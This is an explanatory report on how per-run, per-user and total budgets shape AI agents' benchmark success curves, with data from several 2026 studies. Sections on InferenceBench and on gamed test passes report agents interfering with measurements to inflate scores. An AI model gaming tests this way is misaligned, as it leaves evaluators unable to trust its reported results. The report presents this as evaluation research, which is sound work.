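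Mathematical proofs are well suited to repeated runs, because a program can check whether each proof is correct. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a benchmark of 68 problems that Paul Erdős posed or made well known, all unsolved as of August. An agent has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

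GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. Every unsuccessful attempt ended because it ran out of budget. Writing a proof in Lean can use much of the money even after the agent has found the argument. In an earlier case, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, the model solved five problems.

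| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The agent solved none of the other problems in 172 attempts. This is close to the extreme case in which an agent always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. The agent had solved problems 74 and 126 within $300, so repeating those runs did not increase the number of problems solved. All four successful runs on the other three solved problems cost more than $300, which suggests that the larger budgets mattered more than the repetition. An agent told it had only $300 might have worked more economically, so repeated $300 runs could have solved one of those three.

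The pass@k formula, given a score of 3% and about three attempts per problem, predicts between five and six solved problems, which happens to be close to the actual five. But the formula assumes that every problem has a 3% chance of being solved on each attempt, whereas the agent solved two problems every time and never solved most of the others.

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run. The additional $200,000 bought three more solved problems, at about $67,000 each, although the successful runs themselves cost at most $1,384. Most of the money went on problems the agent didn't solve, and nobody could have known in advance which those would be.

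For this reason, a report of a solved problem needs to include the failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that announcements of mathematical results by AI often omit the number of attempts and the cost. Readers then can't tell whether a solution was likely or the product of a very expensive search.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. At least 12 of the problems that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve were therefore solved within two months, so its failures don't show that the problems were beyond AI or human mathematicians. The solutions came from other methods or models, so they don't show how Astra would have done with more money.

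### What a cap does when runs can be repeated

If a capped run still has some chance of solving a task, repeated runs can make up for the cap, but the cost may be high. The number of runs needed for a 90% chance of success is

k = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

If runs are independent, an agent with a 20% success rate per run needs 11 runs for a 90% chance of at least one success. At 5% it needs 45 runs, and at 1% it needs 230. If the success rate is zero, no number of runs is enough. A cap on each run therefore does the most harm on tasks that need more work than one capped run allows.

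In the earlier benchmark of ten tasks with fixed token needs, one run of 51.2 million tokens per task solves all ten. Eight runs of 6.4 million tokens per task use the same total but solve only seven, and more runs at that cap would never solve the other three. No model finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens, so there is little reason to expect a complete attack from many 10-million-token runs. This limit doesn't apply if each run can continue from the files and notes of the last one, because the runs are then parts of one longer attempt.

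An evaluator can use a single set of long runs to decide between a few long runs and many short ones, as McFadyen and colleagues did. For each possible cap, the evaluator estimates how often the agent solves each task within it, calculates pass@k for the number of runs the total budget allows, and averages over tasks. This method requires at least k runs per task, and preferably more, because with exactly k runs the pass@k estimate for each task can only be 0 or 100%. The method also assumes that the agent would work the same way if it knew about the shorter cap.

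Anyone who publishes a score should also report the cap on each run, the number of runs, the total cost and how the final answer was chosen. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same models with the same total token allowance scored 42% with one run and 61% with ten, provided that a grader could pick out the correct answer.

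## Finding out why a curve has flattened

A flattened success-budget curve shows that extra budget produced few extra successes, but not why. One agent may have declared itself finished after using a tenth of its budget, while another used its whole budget on an approach that couldn't work, and their curves can look identical. The easiest way to tell these cases apart is to record how each unsolved run ended.

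### What the end of a run suggests

| How unsolved runs ended | Likely effect of a larger budget | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The cap stopped a run that was making progress | More successes | A higher cap |
| The agent submitted a wrong answer or gave up | None | A prompt to check the work and continue |
| The agent kept repeating an answer or action | Little | A fresh run |
| The history filled the context window | None | Compaction |
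| The tests rejected a working solution | None | Repairing or removing the task |

An agent can also repeat itself until the cap stops it, so the evaluator has to read some capped runs before concluding that they needed more budget. Model E, for example, often reached its token limit on Cybench but gained almost nothing from larger budgets.

If an agent works the same way under a higher cap, raising the cap can increase its success rate by at most the share of runs that the old cap stopped. For example, if the old cap stopped 5% of runs, raising it can add at most 5 percentage points.

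### How runs ended in AISI's study

McFadyen and colleagues recorded how every run in their main experiment ended. Their scaffold stopped a run when a separate language model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent. The table shows the runs in which agents learned whether each answer was correct.

| Benchmark | Solved | Stopped for repeating an answer | Used all tokens | Unsolved runs that used all tokens |
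|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 1% |
| HealthBench | 0% | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 8% |
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 14% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 39% |

HealthBench shows no solved runs because only a perfect score ended a run there, and no agent achieved one.

These endings help show whether a higher token cap would raise scores. By the 1-point convention, three of the six models were still improving on SWE-Bench Pro at 30 million tokens with feedback. But only 0.3% of those runs, or about nine out of 3,000, were still going when the tokens ran out. Even if all nine belonged to one model and would have succeeded, that model would have gained less than 2 points. In this scaffold, a higher cap would therefore add almost nothing on SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, both the rising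 curves and the endings indicate that the cap was still stopping useful work, although removing it could add at most 13 points on average.

Without feedback, 34.5% of Terminal-Bench runs used all their tokens, compared with 7.9% on SWE-Bench Pro and less than 6% on each of the other three benchmarks. These figures have to be read differently because they include solved runs. An agent that doesn't know it has succeeded may submit the same correct answer three times, which the scaffold records as a repeated answer. The 92.1% of SWE-Bench Pro runs that ended in a repeated answer therefore include many successes.

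The rule against repetition is also a kind of cap, because an agent it stops might have found a new answer on its next attempt. The model that judges whether answers are equivalent may also be stricter on some benchmarks than on others. Repetition doesn't show that the model lacks the ability to solve the task. Nearly half the runs with feedback on Humanity's Last Exam ended this way, yet splitting the budget into fresh runs still helped a great deal there. It added little on SWE-Bench Pro. Only repeated runs of the same task can show whether starting again would help.

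### When the history no longer fits

Without compaction, a run has to end when its history fills the context window. If the window holds W tokens and each step adds g tokens, this happens after W/g steps. By the formula for re-reading, the agent has then read about

W² / (2g)

tokens in total. With a window of 200,000 tokens and 500 new tokens per step, the run ends at step 400, after about 40 million tokens. At 1,100 tokens per step, it ends after about 18 million. A token cap above that total has no effect, so the curve flattens there however capable the model is. A million-token window raises the first figure to a billion.

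AISI avoided this problem by using compaction. An evaluator who doesn't use compaction can check for the problem by comparing the final history lengths of unsolved runs. If many runs ended at nearly the same history length but with different token totals, they probably ran out of room in the context window.

If each compaction summary drops something the agent needs, the agent may reopen the same files and repeat tests it has already run. The log will show that the run used its whole budget, but a better summary might have helped more than a larger cap.

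### One hour of scientific programming

Time limits can produce very different curves for agents with similar final scores. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen agents an hour for each of 85 hard tasks in software that simulates plasmas, stars, oceans and the atmosphere. The agent had to repair a defect or rebuild a missing part, and its results had to match a hidden reference.

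| Agent | Solved by 20 minutes | Solved by 60 minutes | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.1% | 63.1% | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.3% | 67.1% | 11.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.6% | 64.6% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | Under 10% | Under 40% | 30.2 |

At ten minutes, Astra had solved almost twice as many tasks as Fable, which overtook it at about 31 minutes. A 20-minute limit would have put Astra first and made Qwen look almost unable to do the tasks. Geng and colleagues took these figures from one-hour runs and did not rerun the tasks with shorter limits. Fable's final lead is also uncertain, because its score counts only one attempt per task. The curves also depend on how fast each company serves its model.

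How the attempts ended explains much of the difference. Astra took 9.4 minutes per task on average, so it usually stopped long before the one-hour limit. Qwen used the whole hour in 37.3% of its attempts, and its failed attempts lasted 48.5 minutes on average. A longer limit might well help Qwen, but it would probably do nothing for Anthropic's small Haiku model, which never ran out of time. Haiku's failed attempts averaged 7.7 minutes, and about three quarters of all its attempts did not improve the code.

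Geng and colleagues had a model-assisted reviewer examine 358 attempts by the two leading agents, Fable and Astra, to find out why 125 of the attempts had failed. The reviewer attributed 71% of Fable's failures and 65% of Astra's, weighted by task, to mismatches with numerical conventions in the surrounding code. In one plasma simulation, all three Astra attempts omitted the same rule about when to keep the previous time step. The resulting code ran and matched the reference at low resolution but diverged from it at high resolution.

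Extra time is unlikely to fix an error that the agent can't see. In another task, Astra corrected the wrong routine and then tested its code by comparing repeated runs. The comparison passed because the code gave the same results each time, even though the original defect was still there. A longer run would help only if something prompted the agent to test against a better reference.

Faults in the tasks may also have caused some of these failures. Geng and colleagues checked that a known correct solution passed each task, which shows that the tasks can be solved. The tests might still reject other valid solutions, a fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewer could not explain 17 failures, often because a plausible reconstruction still disagreed with the reference. No domain experts certified the review, so its percentages are only a guide to likely causes.

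Repeated attempts give firmer evidence about whether restarting would help. Astra had mixed results on only eight of the 85 tasks, succeeding in one or two of its first three attempts at each. Taking the best of three attempts would therefore gain between a third and two thirds of a task over the average attempt on each of those eight, or 3 to 6 percentage points across the benchmark. The Gemini agent had mixed results on 33 tasks, which gives 13 to 26 points by the same calculation. Restarting would therefore help Gemini far more than Astra, though both gains require a verifier that can pick out the successful attempt.

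### Up to eight hours to speed up a model

*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), by researchers at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, measures how much faster an agent can make a small language model run on one H100 processor. The score is the speedup over an unoptimised version. If the agent's final server doesn't work, loses too much accuracy or breaks the rules, the run counts as no speedup (1×). The standard time limit is two hours, but the researchers also tested three Claude 4.5 models with limits of one, four and eight hours.

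| Time limit | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.92× | 2.42× |
| 2 hours | 2.96× | 3.37× |
| 4 hours | 2.92× | 3.31× |
| 8 hours | 2.81× | 3.24× |

The third model, Haiku 4.5, improved slowly, from 1.05× at one hour to 1.35× at eight. The Tübingen researchers say the two stronger models declined partly because more of their final servers were invalid at longer time limits, including some from agents that had gamed the score. They don't report how many servers were invalid at each limit.

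The scores fell by only 0.15 and 0.13 between two and eight hours, which is too small a decline to be convincing when each two-hour score has a standard error of about 1.0. Even the improvement from one hour to two is only about one standard error. The data show no benefit from the extra six hours, but the true effect could as easily be a moderate gain as a moderate loss.

Comparing the agents with a simple automated search gives better evidence about why they plateaued. Given two hours to try different settings of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, the search reached a speedup of 11.53×, while the best agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 8.08×. The agents therefore plateaued well below the speedup that was achievable within the time limit.

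The agents usually explored very little. They chose vLLM in 94% of the 180 standard runs, and in the median run they tried only one distinct set of non-default settings. When an agent restarted its server, it left the settings unchanged 81% of the time. The scaffold kept prompting agents to continue until time ran out, so anyone looking only at the hours used would have thought they needed the whole budget. Counting the different ideas each agent tested would have shown how little they explored.

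Better instructions greatly improved one agent's results within the same two hours. The researchers told agents to measure a starting point, change one setting at a time, record each result and save the last 15 minutes for checking. Claude Opus 4.7's speedup rose from 2.25× to 8.61×, and eleven of its twelve runs ended with a valid server, up from five. GPT-5.4, which already had ten valid runs out of twelve, improved only from 5.08× to 5.51×. If an agent's main problem is that it breaks its own work, a longer limit gives it more chances to do so.

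The scoring rule makes such breakage visible. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.89× for its final servers, but 7.77× when the researchers scored the best valid server from each run. GLM-5's score barely changed, from 6.20× to 6.36×, because it usually kept its best result.

### Agents that leave time unused

The InferenceBench scaffold made agents continue, but many benchmarks let them stop whenever they choose. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents between 40 minutes and two hours to train models for tasks such as classifying images or forecasting temperatures. They ran each agent five times on each of seven tasks. Most agents typically used all their time, but OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 used 50.15% of its time on average.

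Codex still had the best average score on three of the seven tasks. It often trained two to four small models in parallel, combined their predictions and stopped once the combination scored well. Kampa and colleagues suggest it was saving tokens, though they have no direct evidence of this. The agent may instead have judged its solution good enough.

Stopping early matters more when another agent has shown that a better result is possible. On a task that required labelling every pixel of an image, Codex averaged 0.786 on a measure of overlap with the correct labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.832. Sonnet had improved its predictions by averaging them over the original image and mirrored copies. Codex might have found a similar improvement with its unused time, but Kampa and colleagues didn't test this by instructing it to continue.

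Using all the available time does not guarantee a better result either. Qwen 3.6 Plus often launched 20 to 30 training scripts per run on the heaviest tasks but had the lowest overall score, while Claude Opus 4.7 typically launched five to eight and had the highest. On one task, all 36 of Qwen's scripts in a single run used the same basic type of model. Opus compared several types and then concentrated on the most promising one.

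The same problem occurs in PostTrainBench, where some agents stopped after two to four of their ten hours. Becker and his co-author consider these agents underelicited, meaning that the test failed to bring out their full ability.

### Whether agents can manage a budget

An agent that understood its budget could work quickly under a short limit and keep looking for improvements under a long one. Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* reports experiments on whether agents do this, using GPT-5.4 and SWE-bench Verified. Ramp sells software for managing company spending, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that spending controls should be separate from the agent.

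Ramp allowed 50,000 tokens per task, showed the agent how many it had left, and warned in the prompt that exceeding the budget would fail the task. If the count included the history resent at each step, the budget would allow only about 13 steps at 500 new tokens per step. In more than 14,000 messages from several model families, the agents never mentioned the budget, and their token use and success rates barely changed. Grading them on how few tokens they used made no visible difference. They also had a tool for requesting more tokens but never called it in over 5,000 steps.

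When Ramp forced the agent to decide at the limit whether to continue, the prompt's wording strongly affected the agent's choice. The agent extended its budget 97% of the time when continuing was the default, and 79% of the time when the prompt presented both options neutrally. Extending this often isn't necessarily a mistake, because continuing is right if most of these runs would go on to succeed.

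Ramp then asked six other controllers, including a separate copy of GPT-5.4, to decide from a summary of the agent's commands, changed files and tests. It selected 100 runs that had reached the limit, half of which would have succeeded with more tokens, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The controllers were right 49% to 67% of the time, and with 100 runs only the top two, Claude Opus 4.7 and Haiku 4.5, clearly beat guessing.

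The even split is a sensible way to test judgement, but it means the experiment can't be used to estimate how often a stopped run would succeed with more budget. Ramp also describes the results inconsistently. It says that four of the six models approved an extension in almost every case, but its accuracy figures imply that each model did so in only 53% to 59% of cases.

The controllers also denied extensions to 28% to 42% of the runs that would have succeeded, which matters more for measuring ability. Using them to stop apparently hopeless runs would have turned many successes into failures. When Ramp gave the controllers the actual probability of success for each run, all six made the right choice every time. They could weigh a known probability against a cost but could not estimate that probability well from the state of the work.

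Earlier research suggests something similar. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, a larger search budget barely changed what Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Ramp cites the paper for the view that a visible budget helps only when a separate system tracks it and plans around it. The InferenceBench instructions fit this view because they assigned a specific task for the last 15 minutes instead of just stating the time limit.

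The main evidence that agents can use at least some budget information comes from Gao and Peng, whose Claude 4 Sonnet agent seemed to change how it worked when it could see how many steps remained. Steps may be easier to plan with than tokens, since an agent can tell that it has five actions left but not how many tokens the next test will return.

Training may contribute to the problem. Geng and colleagues used their scientific tasks to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, with limits on both steps and tokens. In one run, they counted every attempt that reached a limit as a failure and trained the model on that result. The average reward rose from 0.34 to 0.57, then fell to 0.08. The model learned to write less at each step, from 1,125 tokens down to 327, but it didn't learn to finish the task. It took more steps instead, until it averaged nearly the maximum of 50.

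Geng and colleagues then stopped training the model on the text of cut-off attempts, but still counted those attempts in the average reward. In the comparison run, the reward rose from 0.49 to 0.91, and the share of attempts that reached a limit fell from 28.9% to 2.3%, with the limits unchanged. An agent that often reaches its limit may therefore need better training as much as a larger budget, although this evidence comes from one small model.

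### When gaming the test changes the curve

Even a complete record of how runs ended can be misleading if some of the successes aren't real. Suppose an agent legitimately solves 50 of 100 tasks within 5 million tokens. Between 5 and 20 million tokens, it finds ways to pass the tests for ten more tasks without doing the work, and it fails the other 40.

| How the evaluator treats the ten gamed runs | Success at 5 million | Success at 20 million |
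|---|---|---|
| As failures | 50% | 50% |
| As successes | 50% | 60% |
| Leaves them out | 56% | 56% |

The curve rises only if the evaluator accepts the gamed results. Counting them as failures may be slightly too strict, because the agent might have found an honest solution if it had continued. Leaving them out is probably too generous, since an agent is more likely to look for a shortcut on a task it can't solve.

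With real agents, the choice can matter far more than this. It changed METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20, so a modest change in the slope of a success-budget curve means little until someone has checked the late successes.

Open-ended scores are even more vulnerable to gaming because a gamed result can be arbitrarily large. In InferenceBench, one GPT-5.3 Codex run reported a speed of 118 million tokens per second after the agent interfered with the measurement. The run passed the accuracy test with 122 correct answers out of 500, against a threshold of 121.6. A separate agent that inspects each run for violations flagged 11 of the 180 standard runs, and the benchmark scored them as having no speedup.

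This rule can also make a curve fall as the budget grows. If an agent has a valid 3× speedup after two hours and then replaces it with a gamed result, its score drops to 1×. If the evaluator accepted the gamed result, the extra hours would instead look extremely productive. An evaluator can separate the two effects by plotting the best valid result at each budget alongside the share of runs flagged for gaming.

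## Estimating how much a cap limits an agent

A company may cap its agents to keep its bills down, while a model provider may cap its users so that none of them can run a long cyberattack. Either can estimate the effect of a cap by comparing success at two budgets on a success-budget curve. The estimate takes five steps:

1. State what the cap has to save or prevent.
2. Find a curve for tasks of that kind, in the same unit as the cap.
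3. Subtract the success rate at the cap from the success rate at the budget agents would otherwise have.
4. Check whether the curve was still rising at the largest budget tested.
5. Recalculate the loss for users who can run the agent more than once.

### Choosing the curve

A company that wants to save money needs a curve for its ordinary work, averaged over many tasks. It should also compare the cap with stopping runs once they look finished. In Guo and colleagues' tests, stopping runs this way cut costs by about a third with almost no loss of success.

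A provider that wants to prevent attacks needs a curve of attack success against budget, measured with a strong agent and up to the largest budget an attacker could afford. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a curve indicates what people could do at different levels of funding, from those with little money at the low end to the well-funded at the high end.

An average over everyday tasks is a poor guide to misuse. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ord (2025) explains that someone who wants to misuse a model may need it to perform well on only a few tasks, and can then spend far more on each than a normal user would. He considers increases as large as 100,000-fold. He also notes that extra spending often stops helping after a few tenfold increases, so the curve should extend far enough to show where that happens.

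If the curve is in tokens and the cap is in dollars, an average price per token gives a poor conversion. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) broke down an agent's tokens and their cost on coding tasks, using list prices for the model Kimi K3. At the lowest thinking setting, repeated text made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the bill, while the model's output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the bill. So a token cap mostly limits how much the agent re-reads, while a dollar cap mostly limits how much it writes. Pricing each type of token in the logs separately, at the rates of the provider that will run the agent, gives a better conversion.

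### The loss at the cap

If y(B) is the success rate at budget B, lowering the budget from B₀ to B₁ loses

L = y(B₀) − y(B₁).

On SWE-Bench Pro, lowering the cap from 30 million tokens to 16 million reduces the agents' success rate by about 0.3 percentage points. The agents solved about 67% of the tasks at the higher cap, so they would lose roughly one success in 250.

With feedback, only 0.3% of runs used all 30 million tokens, so removing the limit could add at most another 0.3 points. A 16-million-token cap therefore lowers the success rate by at most about 0.6 points compared with no limit.

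The same calculation for Terminal-Bench gives a much wider range. With feedback, lowering the cap from 10 million tokens to 7.3 million loses 1.2 points, but 13.2% of the runs were unfinished at 10 million. The full loss from the lower cap is therefore between 1.2 and 14.4 points, and only longer runs can narrow this range. Both upper limits hold only if agents work the same way with a higher cap and the scaffold still stops them for repeating an answer.

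AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each evaluation by checking whether a model stops solving additional tasks as its budget grows. A success curve that ends below that budget gives only a lower bound on how much the cap reduces the agent's success.

A cap that barely reduces an agent's success rate may also save few tokens. Lowering the cap on SWE-Bench Pro from 30 million to 16 million tokens saves 14 million on each run that would have used the full budget. With feedback, such runs are so rare that the saving averaged over all runs is only about 42,000 tokens. Without feedback, 7.9% of runs used the full budget, many of them after the agent had already solved the task, and the average saving is about 1.1 million tokens. The lower cap is therefore most useful for agents that can't tell when they have finished.

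### A tenfold cut on cyber tasks

On cyber tasks, the same kind of cut has a much larger effect. AISI estimated the frontier's 80% time horizon at about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. If the horizon H grows as a power q of the budget B, then

q = log(14/2) / log(50/2.5) ≈ 0.65.

Cutting the budget to a tenth shortens the horizon by about 78% (10⁻⁰·⁶⁵ ≈ 0.22). Cutting it to about a third halves the horizon.

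This estimate uses two data points, and one of them, the 14-hour horizon, is uncertain. But the other two pairs of horizons in the comparison of task lengths give similar results. A tenfold cut in the budget would shorten the horizon by 75% for the one recent model that AISI describes, and by 83% for GPT-5.3 Codex in the tests by Lyptus. A loss of about three quarters or more is therefore a reasonable estimate for tasks like these.

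The loss would be larger in comparison with an unlimited budget, because success on these tasks was still rising at 50 million tokens.

### Which tasks a cap removes

A shorter horizon lowers success mainly on long tasks. The table below converts the tenfold cut into success rates, using METR's formula and the slope that METR's figures imply for GPT-5 (0.83). The percentages are illustrative, because that slope comes from different tasks and a different model.

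| Time the task takes a person | Success at 50 million tokens | Success at 5 million tokens | Loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 97% | 2 |
| 1 hour | 97% | 91% | 6 |
| 4 hours | 92% | 77% | 15 |
| 14 hours | 80% | 54% | 26 |

The formula spreads the loss smoothly over all tasks, so it probably exaggerates the loss on short ones. An agent that finishes a 15-minute task with a few hundred thousand tokens isn't affected by a cap of 5 million.

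The overall loss depends on the mix of tasks. If 90% of a company's tasks take 15 minutes and the rest take 14 hours, the cut lowers its average success rate by only 4 to 5 points. But the long tasks contain most of the work, so the company loses more than a quarter of its agents' output, measured in the human hours that the completed tasks replace.

A cap limits long tasks whether or not they are harmful. A cap of 10 million tokens would have prevented a complete attack on The Last Ones in a single run, since every model that finished it needed at least 30 million. It would also stop a security team from running an equally long test of its own network. A harmful question that mostly requires knowledge probably needs very few tokens, as the medical questions in HealthBench did. A cap low enough to block the answer would also block almost all useful work, so a provider needs other safeguards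 against short harmful tasks.

### Caps per run, per user and in total

A cap on each run doesn't limit how many runs a user can start. In the table above, the agent solves 54% of the 14-hour tasks with 5 million tokens. Ten such runs use as many tokens as one 50-million-token run, which solves 80%. Together, the ten runs could solve anywhere from 54% of the tasks to nearly all of them, depending on how success varies between tasks, so the evaluator has to apply the formula for repeated runs to each task separately.

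On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs of 3 million tokens solved slightly more tasks than one run of 30 million. A per-run cap of 3 million tokens would therefore not reduce the number of tasks solved there, as long as the user has the budget for ten runs and tests to identify the correct fix.

A user may also be able to finish a task that exceeds the cap by saving the agent's files and notes and continuing in a new run. Suppose a task needs 40 million tokens, the cap is 10 million per run, and each run after the first spends 1 million catching up. The task then takes five runs and 44 million tokens, 10% more than without the cap. If catching up takes 5 million, the task takes seven runs and 70 million tokens, 75% more than without the cap.

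A cap on each user's total applies to both repeated and continued runs, but the user still decides how to divide it. An allowance of 50 million tokens a day is enough for a hundred tasks of half a million tokens or a single run of 50 million. Ord notes that users can match the amount of computation to the task, for example by using 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy one. A daily allowance sized for ordinary work therefore won't reliably prevent very long runs. Users can also open several accounts or move to another provider. If the allowance grows with the price of the subscription, it mainly restricts the users who pay least.

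A cap on total use, such as a company's whole monthly budget, limits how many long tasks agents can do but not whether they can do one. Ten billion tokens cover 10,000 runs of 1 million tokens each, 200 runs of 50 million, or ten runs at the 1-billion-token limit that Epoch AI used for most of MirrorCode. Ord applies the same reasoning to a developer's chips: if each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. That limit greatly reduces a model's immediate effect on the economy, but it hardly restricts someone who needs a single success.

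These caps don't apply to people who run a model on their own hardware, whether the developer published the model or they stole it. Ord argues that a stolen model is worth less if it needs a lot of computation for each task, because the thief still has to pay for the computation. He makes an exception for thieves who need only a few tasks done.

### Newer models under a token cap

Models can do more with a fixed number of tokens as they improve. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. A token cap therefore allowed almost nine times as much work after eight months. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost of that score fell only about threefold, and a dollar cap allowed only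 about three times as much work. The comparison covers only two models at one score, and the models used different reasoning settings.

Similar arithmetic suggests that a tenfold tighter token cap would delay progress on cyber tasks by less than a year. Shortening the horizon by 78% undoes a little over two doublings. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, newer models would recover that loss in about ten months, or sooner if they keep exceeding the trend.

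The gap between capped and uncapped agents may also widen. AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If both trends continued for a year, the horizon at the larger budget would grow from seven to about 20 times the horizon at the smaller one. The capped agents would still handle much longer tasks than they do now. A provider trying to prevent a particular attack should watch how long a task the capped agent can do. The gap matters more to an evaluator who wants to know how much capability a capped test misses.

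### Inference and training rules

Ord's main concern is that larger budgets weaken rules based on how much computation went into training a model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. An earlier version of his argument, Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing computation at use, or inference, with computation in pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text:

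effective tenfold increases = tenfold increases in pre-training + 0.7 × tenfold increases in inference.

By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference performs like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Capping inference at 100 times the usual amount would reduce this to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, still above the EU threshold. Under the same rule, a tenfold cut in inference sets a model back about as much as a fivefold cut in pre-training, which is one year of growth at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2020 to 2024, though Ord thinks growth has slowed since.

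These numbers are only rough guides. Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas because the benefit of inference depends on the task. His later report gives a range instead, estimating that a tenfold increase in inference can improve a model as much as increasing its pre-training by a factor of 3 to 10. The report recommends that regulators who judge models by their capabilities assume large inference budgets in their tests. A rule could include an inference cap, but the cap would apply to how people use a model, which is harder to check than how its developer trained it.

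### Falling prices under a dollar cap

A dollar cap also limits an agent less as prices fall, and estimates of how fast they fall differ widely. Epoch AI estimates that prices fall 13-fold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Epoch researchers Luke Emberson and David Roodman find the cheapest model that reaches each score on five benchmarks at a given time, taking into account the number of tokens it uses. For example, OpenAI's o3 answered difficult science questions for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched its score for 0.04 cents per question.

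*The Price of Progress* (2025), from the MIT FutureTech research group, finds that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model capability based on benchmark scores. The price per token at constant model capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

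The table shows what each estimate would mean for a $10 cap if prices kept falling at the same rate.

| Estimate | Price it follows | Fall per year | Worth of $10 after a year, at today's prices | Time to offset a tenfold tighter cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 13-fold | $130 | 11 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | A given level of performance | 5- to 10-fold | $50 to $100 | 12 to 17 months |
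| Zhu | A token at constant capability | 1.7-fold | $17 | 4.5 years |

Much of the disagreement arises because these studies track different prices. Zhu's per-token index leaves out savings from models that need fewer tokens. An August 2026 version of the paper drew a conclusion about the price per completed task, but the November revision withdraws it because the data show neither a rise nor a fall. Zhu had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to apply them to every earlier month. The task data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch's data. These data therefore can't confirm or contradict the 13-fold figure.

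The result also depends on the choice of models and dates. Among the most capable models in Zhu's data, the lowest price per token fell by 57% a year, so following the cheapest option explains only a small part of the gap. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, Zhu's method gives a 7-fold annual fall, or about 22-fold when models are weighted by use, though both figures have wide margins of error. The full index did not fall from January to July 2026.

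More recent evidence on prices is mixed. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks. But the median price change between July and August was zero among the 203 models Zhu could compare.

For someone setting a dollar cap, the right estimate of how fast prices fall depends on how users choose models. Epoch's figure suits users who always switch to the cheapest model that can do the job. Users who stay with one model save very little, because the prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year in Zhu's data. An attacker is more likely to switch than a company that has built its software around one provider. All these estimates rest largely on benchmark scores. Epoch's five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so prices for long software or cyber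 tasks may have fallen at a different rate.

The cost of a capability falls fastest when the capability is new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Epoch found that the cost of a newly reached score falls by about 66% a quarter at first (about 75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (about 5-fold a year). *The Price of Progress* also finds that the cost of high performance falls almost 32-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest level. A dollar cap meant to keep a new capability out of reach therefore becomes less effective most quickly just after the capability appears.

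In its February 2026 analysis of inference costs, Epoch AI imagines a difficult software project that would cost $50,000 for the first capable AI to complete. It estimates that such costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a $2,000 cap would block the project for 17 months to two years.

Falling prices can also raise a company's total bill, because teams respond by using more tokens. *The Harness Effect* (2026) points out that total spending can rise even while the cost of each task falls. A company with a fixed overall budget therefore needs a cap on total spending as well as on each run.

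### From a benchmark to actual use

There is fairly strong reason to expect a cap to restrict agents on long tasks, since even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens needed more of them as tasks got longer. The size of the effect in actual use is much less certain, because feedback, scaffolds and the mix of tasks differ from those in a benchmark.

AISI finds the largest gains from extra tokens where agents can check their work and recover from mistakes, as in coding, cybersecurity and mathematics. Gains may be smaller where feedback is missing, late or unreliable. A coding benchmark may therefore overstate how much a cap hurts a team whose agents write market reports. But that team also has no test to pick the best of several short runs, so it can't make up for the cap by running the agent more times.

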